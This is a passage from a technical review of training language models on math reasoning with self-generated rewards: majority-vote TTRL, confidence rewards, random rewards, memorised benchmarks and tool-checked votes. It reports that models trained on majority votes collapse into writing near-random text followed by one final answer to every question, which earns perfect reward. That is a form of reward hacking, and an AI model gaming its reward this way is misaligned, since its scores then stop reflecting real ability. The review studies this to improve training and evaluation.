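Only the last five are rewarded correctly, so reward accuracy is 50%. The true-positive rate is 0 out of 2 and the false-positive rate is 3 out of 8, which gives a J of −0.375. Training on these rewards pushes the model away from the right answer.

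The same holds for any problem. Let $a$ be the share of samples that are right and $m$ the share that end in the majority answer. If the vote is right, it accepts every right sample and no wrong one, so J is 1. If the vote is wrong, it rejects every right sample and accepts a share $m/(1-a)$ of the wrong ones, so

$$J = -\frac{m}{1-a}$$

as long as at least one sample is right. On a given problem, the vote is therefore either a perfect checker or a misleading one, and never merely noisy. Reward accuracy on a problem with a wrong vote is $1 - a - m$, which is high when the model is rarely right and its mistakes are scattered.

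This explains the AIME figures better. For overall reward accuracy to reach 92% with 37% of the labels right, reward accuracy must have averaged about 87% on the problems where the vote was wrong, which makes $a + m$ about 13%. On a typical one of those problems, J would be only about −0.1, compared with 1 wherever the vote was right. But training then lowers J further. If a wrong answer wins the vote with 10% of the samples, each of those samples gets an advantage of 3, so the answer becomes more common and $m$ grows.

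*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect when TTRL was applied to Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the MATH training set. Label accuracy stayed at about 70%, but reward accuracy fell from about 95% to about 80%. These figures imply that, on problems where the majority vote was wrong, the share of samples wrongly rewarded or penalized rose from about 17% to 67%. If the model came to give only one answer to each problem, reward accuracy would fall to the level of label accuracy.

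### Wrong majorities and unlucky votes

A vote can go wrong because the model favours a wrong answer. It can also go wrong by bad luck, when the model favours the right answer but happens to produce another one more often in that group of samples. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate these errors for questions with two possible answers. If the model gives the right answer with probability $\rho$, the chance that a vote among $n$ samples differs from the model's real favourite is at most

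$$e^{-2n(\rho - 1/2)^2}$$

Bad luck therefore becomes exponentially less likely as the number of samples grows. If the model's favourite is wrong, however, more samples only make the wrong result more certain. The exact chances of a wrong vote, rounded, are:

| Samples in the vote | Model right 60% of the time | Model right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32% | 68% |
| 33 | 12% | 88% |
| 65 | 5% | 95% |

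With more than two possible answers, the right one only has to be the most common to win the vote. In the earlier example with 15 possible answers, 30% was enough because the mistakes were spread evenly. Voting therefore suits questions with numerical answers better than yes-or-no questions.

Wang and colleagues designed a variant of DPO that makes more cautious updates when a vote is close. They don't try to correct wrong majorities, because a decisive wrong majority can't be distinguished from a decisive right one without outside information. In their comparison, ordinary TTRL improved performance on 23 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark, worsened it on four and collapsed on three. They reported results for the final model of each run, which include damage that peak scores would miss. In the worst completed run, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct fell from 39.5% to 10.9% on a set of 1,351 maths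 questions.

### Where repeated voting leads

He and colleagues proved that repeated voting on a problem eventually leaves only the majority answer. Let $p$ be the probability that a sample ends in that answer. In each round, training maximizes the average reward minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the model at the start of the round. The ideal solution multiplies the probability of every sample by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Majority samples have a reward of 1 and the rest 0, so the new probability of the majority answer is

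$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

The odds make the pattern clearer:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Each round multiplies the odds by the same factor. After $k$ rounds from a starting probability $p_0$, the probability left for all other answers is at most

$$1 - p_k \le \frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\,e^{-k/\beta}$$

so it shrinks geometrically towards zero. Nothing in the derivation refers to the correct answer.

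For the model that gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, setting $\beta = 1$ gives:

| Round | Majority answer (wrong) | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% |
| 1 | 64% | 18% |
| 2 | 83% | 8% |
| 3 | 93% | 3% |
| 4 | 97% | 1% |

The theorem assumes that the same answer wins every vote and that every update makes this answer more probable. The first assumption is likely to hold if the model draws enough samples. Real updates move the model only part of the way to the ideal solution, so training is slower than in the theorem. As in STaR, training doesn't favour sound reasoning over unsound reasoning that ends in the same answer.

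### Rise, fall and the size of the dataset

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a collection of about 17,000 maths problems, and tested it on AIME and AMC. The majority-vote reward kept rising, as the theorem predicts, but accuracy rose and then fell. Early on, training on votes matched or beat training on the true answers. The researchers varied the sampling temperature, batch size, drift penalty and number of samples, and nearly every setting eventually failed. The most stable one lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

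Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, found the same pattern in a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When the model was trained on DAPO with majority votes, its performance on held-out problems peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final level reached with true answers, and then collapsed. By the end, it wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This earns a perfect reward because samples that all agree always match the vote. On two other training sets, the best scores with votes roughly equalled those with true answers.

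A model can develop this habit while its reasoning is still good. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows a model trained on majority votes that simplified a nested fraction to 109/33, correctly added 109 and 33 to get 142, and then gave its final answer as 0.

With small datasets, He and colleagues saw no such collapse. They trained on random subsets of DAPO-17k for 600 steps each, so problems in the smaller subsets repeated many more times.

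| Problems in the training set | Result after 600 steps |
|---|---|
| 32 or 128 | Stable |
| 512, 2,048, 8,192 or 16,384 | Reward rises while accuracy collapses |

Repeat runs used 32, 128 and 512 problems, with three random seeds. All the runs with 512 problems collapsed, and none of those with 32 did. This helps explain TTRL's good results on AIME, which has only 30 problems a year.

Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a model trained on few problems soon settles on one answer to each. Every sample then earns the same reward, so training stops by itself. With thousands of problems, new disagreements keep arising among the model's answers, and giving the same answer to every problem becomes the easiest way to remove them. Measurements by He and colleagues fit this explanation. After 600 steps, the model trained on 32 problems had drifted about half as far from its starting point as the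 one trained on 512.

Stability doesn't mean that the labels are right. He et al. selected 32 problems on which a wrong answer had won the vote with more than 40% of the samples. During training, at most one or two of the majority votes were right at any early step, and none were right after step 100. Accuracy on AIME and AMC still rose.

How soon a model collapses also depends on how good it was at the start. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse under voting also gained more from ordinary training on true answers. He and colleagues therefore propose using a short voting run to choose which model to train, at less than a fifth of the cost of full training. They describe the test as needing no true answers, but they define collapse as a reward accuracy below 1%, which can't be computed without true answers.

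### Do wrong votes cancel out?

Surprisingly, a model can improve by training on wrong answers. The convergence theorem treats each problem separately, but a model uses the same parameters for all of them. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) argues that these shared parameters are why wrong votes do little harm. In its measurements, with 64 or more problems in an update, a problem's own samples accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, and the other problems accounted for the rest. Wrong votes would then matter only if many of them pushed the parameters in the same direction.

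Each problem's contribution to an update can be pictured as an arrow, and the update is the sum of the arrows. If $B$ arrows of length 1 have an average cosine of $\bar\rho$ with one another, the length of their sum is

$$\sqrt{B\,\bigl(1 + (B-1)\bar\rho\bigr)}$$

Unrelated arrows have an average cosine of zero, so 256 of them, each of length 1, add up to a length of 16. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the average cosine between contributions based on true answers was 0.022 on problems where the vote was right, which lengthens the sum of 256 arrows to 41. The errors that wrong votes introduced had an average cosine of about 0.0002, no higher than with random rewards. If a quarter of the 256 problems carried an error of length 1, the errors would add up to about 8. In larger batches, the errors would be even smaller relative to the signal.

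Wilson and colleagues also compared the whole update from majority votes with the whole update from true answers, using the same samples. After they corrected for sampling noise, the cosine between the two updates was 1, within the margin of error, for all five models. In one batch, the majority vote was wrong on 76 problems, but the update from votes still made right answers more likely on 82% of them.

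They flipped some of the true rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base to show that the pattern of errors matters more than their number. They chose the flips either at random or by a rule that reversed the rewards of the longest correct samples and the shortest incorrect ones.

| Rewards flipped | Cosine with the true update, random flips | Cosine, flips by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
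| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Values slightly above 1 come from estimation error. Majority voting gave 7.5% of samples the wrong reward and had a cosine of 0.997, so its errors behaved like random ones across problems. Each wrong vote is a systematic error on its own problem, but the wrong votes on different problems have little in common.

The argument also explains how a model can outperform its initial majority vote. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems. After 20 training steps with majority-vote rewards on other problems, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling without training would correct. Only 4.4% of the majority answers that had been right became wrong.

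Training on true answers still produced a better model than training on votes. On all of MATH-500, the accuracy of a 64-sample vote rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with training on votes and to 84.5% with training on true answers. Single-sample accuracy differed much less, rising 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with true answers. Training on votes had mainly taught the model to give in one attempt the answer it previously reached by majority. Doubling the batch did not close the gap, so something other than imperfect cancellation within a batch must have caused it. Errors from successive updates also accumulated slightly faster than random errors would. The runs used one Qwen model, and the analysis stops at step 20, long before the collapses that He and colleagues and Shafayat and colleagues observed.

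### When right answers disappear

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, take a much darker view. They followed individual problems through TTRL and counted how many the model learned to solve and how many it got worse at. Across three models and two benchmarks, 0.7% of problems were learned and 21.6% degraded. Another 44.5% had been solvable from the start and stayed so. On MATH-500, the damage depended heavily on the model:

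| Model | Learned | Degraded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.2% | 53.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.6% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.4% | 0.8% |

The damage happens early in training. On the MATH-500 problems that Llama ended up getting wrong, the right answer won the vote about 58% of the time at first, but almost never by the last third of training. The share of samples with the right answer fell from 41.1% while the votes were still changing to 3.3% once they had settled. Lin and colleagues call the period before the votes settle the "extinction window". After it, there are hardly any right samples left to reward, and problems rarely recover.

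The flip rate, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next, can be measured without an answer key and can warn of a drop in accuracy. It rises at first, then falls sharply as the votes settle, and this fall comes before accuracy drops. But a low flip rate can't show whether the votes have settled on right or wrong answers.

The comparison of learned and degraded problems makes TTRL look worse than it is, because "learned" covers only problems that the model could not solve at the start. It leaves out those that went from mostly right to always right. Llama's pass@1 on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1% despite the degraded problems. That gain matters to a user who needs one reliable answer, though the average doesn't show how many problems got worse.

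Differences between the experiments explain much of the conflict with Wilson and colleagues' results. Wilson and colleagues trained for a few steps on a large, varied set of problems and tested the model on different ones. Lin and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same benchmark questions they used for testing. Repetition lets a wrong vote reinforce itself, and Wilson and colleagues themselves expect errors to build up when problems are repeated. Model strength also matters, since Qwen3-4B was hardly harmed in Lin and colleagues' experiments. In He and colleagues' run with 32 wrong votes, the model settled firmly on wrong answers to its training problems, but the same model improved on problems it had not trained on.

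Cancellation explains the rise in accuracy better than the fall. When a model gives the same final answer to every question, it makes the same error on every problem, so the effects add up rather than cancel, however large the batch is. The evidence so far doesn't show how a model that makes different mistakes on different problems comes to make the same one on all of them.

The run by He and colleagues doesn't conclusively support the idea that errors cancel out either. It used only 32 problems, so there were few errors to average out, and the gains on AIME and AMC could have come from the model learning to write complete answers in the expected format.

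### Remedies without outside information

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so a small validation set was enough to choose the stopping point. They used 1% of DAPO with its true answers, so this remedy needs a little outside information. Another remedy is to train on only the easiest third of the problems, which needs no outside information if difficulty is measured by the share of samples that gave the most common answer. Trained this way, the model kept improving over three passes and performed about as well as one trained on all of DAPO with the true answers.

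Another option is to take all the votes before training and never update them. The model then can't earn more reward by making its samples agree on some new answer. Shafayat and colleagues found this stable and about as good as TTRL at its best. However, the labels can't improve along with the model. Wilson and colleagues found that frozen labels were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but supplied far less of the true update.

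Co-rewarding, Zhang and colleagues' method, is meant as a compromise. Its first version uses two wordings of each question and labels the samples for each wording with the majority answer to the other. This makes an answer that wins only because of a question's wording less likely to be rewarded. Version II takes the votes from a "teacher", a slowly moving average of the model's past parameters. The teacher improves with the model but lags behind it, so a sudden change in the model's answers doesn't immediately change the labels. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base after training on about 14,000 DAPO problems.

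| Source of labels | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary majority vote | 73.4% | 64.1% | 40.8% |
| Co-rewarding I (two wordings) | 73.8% | 75.9% | 43.8% |
| Co-rewarding II (slow teacher) | 77.8% | 91.9% | 48.5% |
| True answers | 83.6% | 85.1% | 52.9% |

Version I still collapsed on this dataset, though it was stable on MATH. It also had some outside help, because a larger model, Qwen3-32B, rephrased the questions. With version II, label accuracy rose steadily, whereas with ordinary voting it rose briefly and then fell to nearly zero. When Zhang and colleagues froze the teacher, label accuracy stayed flat and most scores were lower. But a slow teacher can't correct a majority that was wrong from the beginning, because it starts with the same preferences as the model.

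CoVerRL, from Pan and colleagues, combines voting with self-judging. After each vote, the model judges whether some of the samples that reached the winning answer are correct. If it judges most of them incorrect, training skips the problem. The model learns to judge from the votes, earning a reward for calling samples with the winning answer correct and samples with the rarest answer incorrect. It also practises revising the samples it has rejected.

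Training a judge on majority votes can work if winning answers are right more often than the rarest ones and the judge learns signs of error that carry over between problems, even though each wrong vote teaches it to accept a wrong answer. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, label accuracy rose from 75% to 88% and reward accuracy stayed above 90%. The model's accuracy at judging its own MATH-500 solutions rose from 55.8% to 81.2%. The filter can drop a problem with a wrong vote, but it can't supply the right answer.

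Pan and colleagues report that CoVerRL's average gains over TTRL for three models were 4.7 to 5.9 points when the model could check and revise its first attempt, and 2.7 to 3.8 points on first attempts alone. Lin and colleagues also tested CoVerRL and found a similar gain of 3.5 points for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but only 1.0 point for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.4 for Qwen3-4B.

Lin and colleagues' remedy, TTRL-Guard, is meant to keep training from eliminating right answers while the votes are still changing. It lowers the rewards on problems with a high flip rate and gives a small reward to any losing answer with at least a quarter of the votes. It also skips many updates on problems where the vote was once contested but has since settled. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, this reduced the share of degraded problems from 60.2% to 28.0% and raised average pass@1 over four benchmarks from 24.1% with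 TTRL to 29.2%. The stronger Qwen models gained two to three points. Losing answers with less than a quarter of the votes don't get the small reward, and on hard problems with scattered samples, the right answer may be among them.

A correct answer in the minority can win if the method uses more than vote counts. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) links the samples in a network, with stronger links between those that share an answer, use similar reasoning and have high confidence. The label comes from the most tightly connected group, which need not be the largest. The paper also derives a threshold for when a correct minority beats a larger wrong group. The method helps when correct solutions resemble one another more closely than wrong ones do, and it can fail when a model makes the same mistake in the same way every time.

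## Confidence rewards, random rewards and misleading score gains

A majority vote compares the model's answers with one another, whereas a confidence reward only measures how confident the model was while writing a sample. A random reward, such as a coin toss, doesn't depend on the sample, so it is a useful control. If random rewards raise a score, the improvement must come from something other than information about correctness.

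### Rewards for confidence

Measuring a model's confidence requires no judge and no extra samples, because the model computes token probabilities anyway. He and colleagues compared four confidence rewards with majority voting. In the formulas, $n$ is the number of tokens in a sample, $\pi_t$ is the model's probability distribution over possible tokens at position $t$, and $\pi_t(y_t)$ is the probability of the token it wrote.

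| Reward | Formula | Result of long training |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}(U \parallel \pi_t)$ | Gradual decline |
| Majority voting | 1 if the final answer is the most common one, otherwise 0 | Gradual decline |
| Probability | $\prod_t \pi_t(y_t)$ | Very short answers |
| Trajectory-level entropy | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t \log \pi_t(y_t)$ | Repetitive text |
| Token-level entropy | $-\frac{1}{n}\sum_t H(\pi_t)$ | Repetitive text |

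The entropy $H$ is zero when the model is certain of the next token and highest when all tokens are equally likely. $D_{\text{KL}}(U \parallel \pi_t)$ measures how far the model's distribution is from the uniform distribution $U$. The reward called trajectory-level entropy is the average log-probability of the tokens.

The four confidence rewards are based on the generator's own confidence, so they favour correct samples only if the model tends to be more confident when it is right.

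The results come from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, trained on the 17,000 DAPO problems with settings tuned separately for each reward. The probability reward favours short answers because it multiplies together the probabilities of all the tokens, each of which is below 1. A 100-token solution with a probability of 0.9 for every token gets a reward of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. A ten-token answer with a probability of 0.7 for every token gets 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03, which is about a thousand times as much.

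Averaging over tokens removes this penalty on length but rewards padding. If the 100-token solution continues with 300 repeated tokens, each with probability 0.999, the geometric mean of its token probabilities rises from 0.9 to 0.97. He and colleagues suggest that averaging would probably fix the probability reward's bias towards short answers, but the average log-probability is the trajectory-level reward, which led to repetition in their own comparison.

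Measuring confidence with a frozen copy of the model doesn't solve the problem. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a model learned to exploit a frozen copy's self-certainty after about 100 steps, while training on the current model's self-certainty stayed stable for 150 steps. Freezing had the opposite effect in self-judging, where it prevented most of the damage. In longer runs by other researchers, training on the current model's self-certainty also collapsed.

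### Training on one problem at a time

To see how a confidence reward affects individual answers, He and colleagues trained the same model on 25 MATH-500 problems, one per run. Each run made 100 passes over its problem, with eight samples per pass and the average log-probability as the reward. They then checked the model's greedy answer, the one it gives when it always picks the most likely token.

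In 22 of the 25 runs, training only sharpened the model's existing answer, making the model more confident in it whether it was right or wrong. In the other three, the greedy answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. The outcome depended on whether the sample with the highest reward was usually correct.

Sharpening on one problem also affected others. In six further runs, the model trained on a single problem for which its most confident sample was usually wrong, yet its greedy answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. These two problems had also improved when the model trained on them directly, so sharpening was already known to help with them. The experiment doesn't show how often sharpening would have changed right answers to wrong ones on other problems.

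### Rewards from a coin toss

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, changing only the reward between runs. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500. The table shows gains in percentage points.

| What earned a reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The true answer | +29.1 | +15.3 |
| The majority answer of the untrained model | +27.1 | – |
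| A wrong answer that had won the vote | +24.1 | +10.2 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 | +10.2 |
| Any answer in the required box | +13.8 | +10.3 |

Shao and colleagues reported accuracy at the last training step, averaged over neighbouring steps, so these gains don't depend on picking a step where accuracy happened to be high.

Random rewards don't favor correct samples, even when the model is often right, because the penalized samples are correct as often as the rewarded ones. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the expected advantage of every sample is zero. A coin toss has a Youden's J of 0, and in Rad and colleagues' programming experiments, training at that value hardly changed the model.

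The model improved by 15 to 20 points whether each sample had a 70%, 50%, 30% or 0.1% chance of a reward, although the speed varied. At 0.1%, with 64 problems per step and 16 samples per problem, only about one problem per step had a rewarded sample. When no samples received a reward, the model didn't change.

The gains from wrong labels are easier to explain, because a wrong label still carries some information. Shao and colleagues suggest that many wrong answers are close to the true ones and come from mostly sound reasoning. A sample also has to contain a readable answer to match any label. Some of the labels may also be correct. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that built labels from answers marked wrong and found that 16.4% of them were correct. They had been marked wrong because the answer key was incomplete or the checker failed to recognize them.

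Other model families responded very differently. OLMo2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only with true answers, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did so only with true answers or majority votes. Random rewards left these models about where they started or made them worse.

### Clipping and existing habits

Shao and colleagues' main explanation is GRPO's clipping rule. In their runs, the model took eight update steps on each batch of samples. Clipping stops a rewarded sample from raising a token's probability further once it is more than 20% above its value at the start of the batch, and stops a penalized sample from lowering it further once it is more than 20% below that value.

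Let $R$ be a token's current probability divided by its value at the start of the batch. With random rewards, upward and downward pushes are equally strong on average, so they cancel unless clipping removes one of them. The average push on $R$ is then

$$\begin{cases} +\mu\,\nabla R & \text{if } R < 0.8 \\ 0 & \text{if } 0.8 \le R \le 1.2 \\ -\mu\,\nabla R & \text{if } R > 1.2 \end{cases}$$

where $\mu$ is a positive number that depends on the size of the advantages. Clipping therefore pulls tokens back towards their earlier probabilities, but it doesn't treat all tokens alike. A token with a probability of 85% would have to exceed 102% before the downward pull began, which is impossible, so clipping can only push it up. A token with a probability of 2% meets the downward pull at 2.4%. On balance, the model becomes more likely to do what it already does most of the time.

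In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such habit is writing Python code in its reasoning, although it cannot run the code and has to guess the output. Before training, it did this in 65% of its MATH-500 answers. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised the overall score to about 59%, accounting for roughly half of the observed gain.

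Other experiments suggest that the habit helps cause the gains. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15.0 points without any training, while the same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points. Rewarding every answer that contained "python" also improved the Qwen2.5-Math models, although the same reward had ruined the models in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, where code was associated with wrong answers. But code can't fully explain the gains. When Shao and colleagues rewarded answers that matched wrong labels, but only if they contained no code, the gain on MATH-500 was just as large.

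The evidence that clipping is the cause is weaker. Without clipping, random rewards brought no improvement on average, but individual runs varied widely and some reached high scores by chance. Two of the three ways of removing clipping also cut the number of updates to an eighth, which could itself explain the smaller effect. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical bound on the effect of clipping, which indicates that the effect is too small to teach the model anything directly. Chen and colleagues argue that clipping instead lowers entropy, and that lower entropy alone does not make a model more accurate.

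### Memorised benchmarks

Another possibility is that the model had seen the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often they reproduced the rest word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
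| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, often without seeing the actual question. On the newer LiveMathBench, the figure was only 2.0%. This gap is strong evidence that the older benchmarks were in its pretraining data.

Random rewards could then raise the score by making the model recall stored solutions more reliably. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that such training makes Qwen2.5 retrieve answers instead of reasoning. The results on AIME 2025, which is newer than all the models Shao and colleagues tested, fit this account. Weak and random rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points, and rewards based on true answers did clearly better.

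For a cleaner test, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions that no model could have memorised. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of these and tested it on 300 others. Rewarding answers for closeness to the true value raised the model's score steadily, until it exceeded the best of 16 samples from the model before this training. Random rewards made training unstable and gave at most marginal gains, and inverted rewards quickly ruined the model.

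This test removes memorisation but also changes the task. These expressions contain no wording to interpret, and a habit of writing code without running it may help less with long calculations than with competition problems. Random rewards might therefore fail here even if habits explained the earlier gains. Shao and colleagues also report that the model still solved familiar benchmark problems after the numbers were changed, so it wasn't only repeating memorised answers. When the story around the numbers was changed, it stopped using code.

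### Strong models and poor prompts

Neither the Python habit nor Qwen's memorised benchmarks can explain gains in other model families. Chen and colleagues report that random rewards also improved Llama models and QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, and argue that stronger models benefit more. Some of the models they tested were distilled, meaning they had already been trained on a stronger model's outputs, which may be why their Llama results differ from those of Shao and colleagues. They also cite Oertell and colleagues, who found no consistent benefit from random rewards and attributed the reported gains to the training algorithm and the way researchers measure accuracy.

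In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, a partly trained OLMo-2 model was trained on inputs that contained no problems, only a maths instruction followed by random tokens, and its samples earned random rewards. Its accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Training on the random tokens without the instruction gave a sharply different result. The instruction asked for reasoning and a final answer in a fixed format, so the model may mainly have learned to respond in the way the test required. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

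A poor prompt can produce much of the same effect by making the untrained model look weaker than it is. Shao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several prompts before any training:

| Prompt | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The model's default prompt | 49.4% |
| "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8% |
| Two prompts from other research groups | 61.6% and 63.2% |
| A paragraph of meaningless placeholder Latin | 68.8% |

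The Latin text raised the score by 19.4 points, nearly as much as 300 steps of training with random rewards did. Wu and colleagues similarly found that much of the apparent gain from training disappeared when they used the untrained model's score without the chat template, the standard text that marks the parts of a conversation, as the baseline. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a claimed improvement in reasoning should at least exceed the gain from changing the prompt alone.

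Gupta and Joshi consider the cause of the random-reward gains an open question, because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. The explanations are also compatible. Clipping or chance may push the model towards its most likely outputs, which may contain useful habits or memorised solutions, or just be in the right format. Wu and colleagues combine clipping and memorisation in their explanation. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues kept the clipping explanation and added that the gains on Qwen models may not reflect a real improvement in capability.

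These results change how TTRL's large gains on the same model and benchmarks should be interpreted. In Shao and colleagues' comparison, training with majority votes beat training with random rewards by 5.7 points, and training with true answers beat random rewards by 7.7. The votes seem to carry useful information, but that information accounts for far less than the full 27.1-point gain. With only 500 test problems, chance could produce a difference of several points.

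### Losses hidden by averages

A real rise in average accuracy can hide serious losses on individual problems. In the majority-vote training that Lin and colleagues tracked, pass@1 stayed flat or rose even though performance worsened on 21.6% of problems.

Suppose a test has 100 problems. A model solves 50 of them 60% of the time, 20 of them 50% of the time, and the remaining 30 never. After training, it always solves the first 50 and never solves the next 20.

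| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 40% | 50% |
| pass@8 | 70% | 50% |
| Problems the model can solve | 70 | 50 |

The trained model is better for a user who needs one answer but worse for further training, because there are 20 more problems on which it will never produce a correct sample to reinforce. Gupta and Joshi describe a real case of this kind, in which training a model on its own wrong answers as labels lowered its pass@k below the untrained model's for every k above 1.

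### Choosing the best checkpoint

Researchers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training. When they report the one with the highest accuracy on a labelled test, they use outside information even if the reward did not. In He and colleagues' majority-vote runs, the reward kept rising after accuracy had started to fall, so researchers could not tell from the reward when to stop. Picking the checkpoint with peak accuracy required an answer key, and a researcher without one would probably have kept training and ended up with a collapsed model. Using labelled scores to choose a learning rate, a prompt or the number of samples also brings in outside information.

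Picking the checkpoint with the best score also exaggerates progress. Suppose training has no effect, and the model has a 50% chance of solving each of 500 problems on every test. The highest of 20 independent test scores will be about 54% on average. On a 30-problem contest such as AIME, it will be about 67%. Averaging several samples per problem reduces this bias, and testing the chosen checkpoint on different problems removes it.

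Researchers can reasonably use labels to choose a checkpoint if they count those labels as part of the method. Shafayat and colleagues did so when they used 1% of the true answers to decide when to stop. A method presented as needing no labels should be judged by its final checkpoint, or by one chosen without labels.

### Controls for a real signal

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol that includes most of the comparisons needed to show that a reward carried information about correctness:

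- Train the same model with random rewards and with rewards for format alone, using the same problems, prompts and number of steps. Only the improvement beyond these baselines is evidence for the reward. Several random seeds are necessary because runs with random rewards can differ widely. The untrained model also needs a good prompt, or the comparison will credit training with what better wording could have achieved.
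- Test more than one model family. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so a habit or memorised benchmark peculiar to Qwen could distort much of the literature. When Shao and colleagues ran TTRL on ten models, it worked consistently on Qwen models but often brought no gain on others.
- Use benchmarks newer than the model, and check older ones by asking the model to complete truncated problems. New contests are often small. With 30 problems and eight samples each, Shao and colleagues warn that differences of less than about two points may mean nothing.
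- Report pass@k along with pass@1. If pass@1 rises while pass@k falls, the model has become more consistent but can solve fewer problems. For multiple-choice questions, pass@k says little at large k, since guessing will eventually hit the right option.
- Count how many problems the model gained and how many it lost, with enough samples per problem to separate real changes from luck. A breakdown by type of problem helps as well. In one audio study that Gupta and Joshi cite, about two thirds of the improvement came from a single template.

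## Adding a small amount of outside checking

On any one problem, a majority vote either grades every sample correctly or marks a wrong answer as right, and the model's own samples aren't enough to tell which. At most one bit of outside information per problem could settle this, whereas the correct answer itself can carry about ten bits if it is an integer from 0 to 999.

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how much it helps to know whether each majority vote is correct. They trained Qwen3 base models on DAPO with majority votes, then repeated the runs with zero weight on every problem whose vote was wrong. The original runs improved and then collapsed, but the repeats stayed stable. Removing the wrong votes was enough to prevent the collapse, even without replacing them with correct answers. Wilson and colleagues had found that wrong votes on different problems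 mostly cancel out over a few training steps, so the damage seems to take longer to build up. Wang and colleagues used the full answer key to find the wrong votes, so a practical method would have to find them with less outside checking.

### Votes weighted by code execution

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) adds only one step to TTRL, which brings in outside information from a Python interpreter. A small coding model reads the problem and each sample, then writes a short program that computes the answer. If the program's output matches the sample's final answer, the sample counts for several votes instead of one.

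In the 17 × 24 example, an ordinary vote picks 398. If the program prints 408 and a verified sample counts five times, 408 gets five votes, 398 gets two and 418 gets one.

Across five models and three maths benchmarks, weighted votes beat TTRL in all 15 comparisons, by 0.6 to 5.0 points. Many of these differences are within the variation between runs, but winning all 15 is unlikely to be luck. The table shows pass@1 on AIME 2024 for three of the models.

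| Model | TTRL | Model writes its own checks | Coding model writes the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.8% | 16.7% | 20.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 13.3% | 16.9% | 17.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.4% | 39.8% | 40.0% |

The coding model had 1.5 billion parameters and itself scored only 1.7% on AIME, so it can't have contributed much mathematical knowledge. When the coding model judged the samples without running code, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 18.3%, so running the code accounts for about half of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's gain.

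In Gupta and Joshi's study, the checks changed the winning answer on 5.4% of AIME problems and 12.9% of MATH-500 problems. The majority was wrong on 73% of AIME problems and 26% of MATH-500 problems. Even if every change was a correction, most of the wrong majority answers on AIME remained.

Checking all 64 samples per problem increased the number of tokens by 61%. But with checking, 16 samples were enough to reach 20.0% on AIME, using 60% fewer tokens than TTRL, which reached 15.8%.

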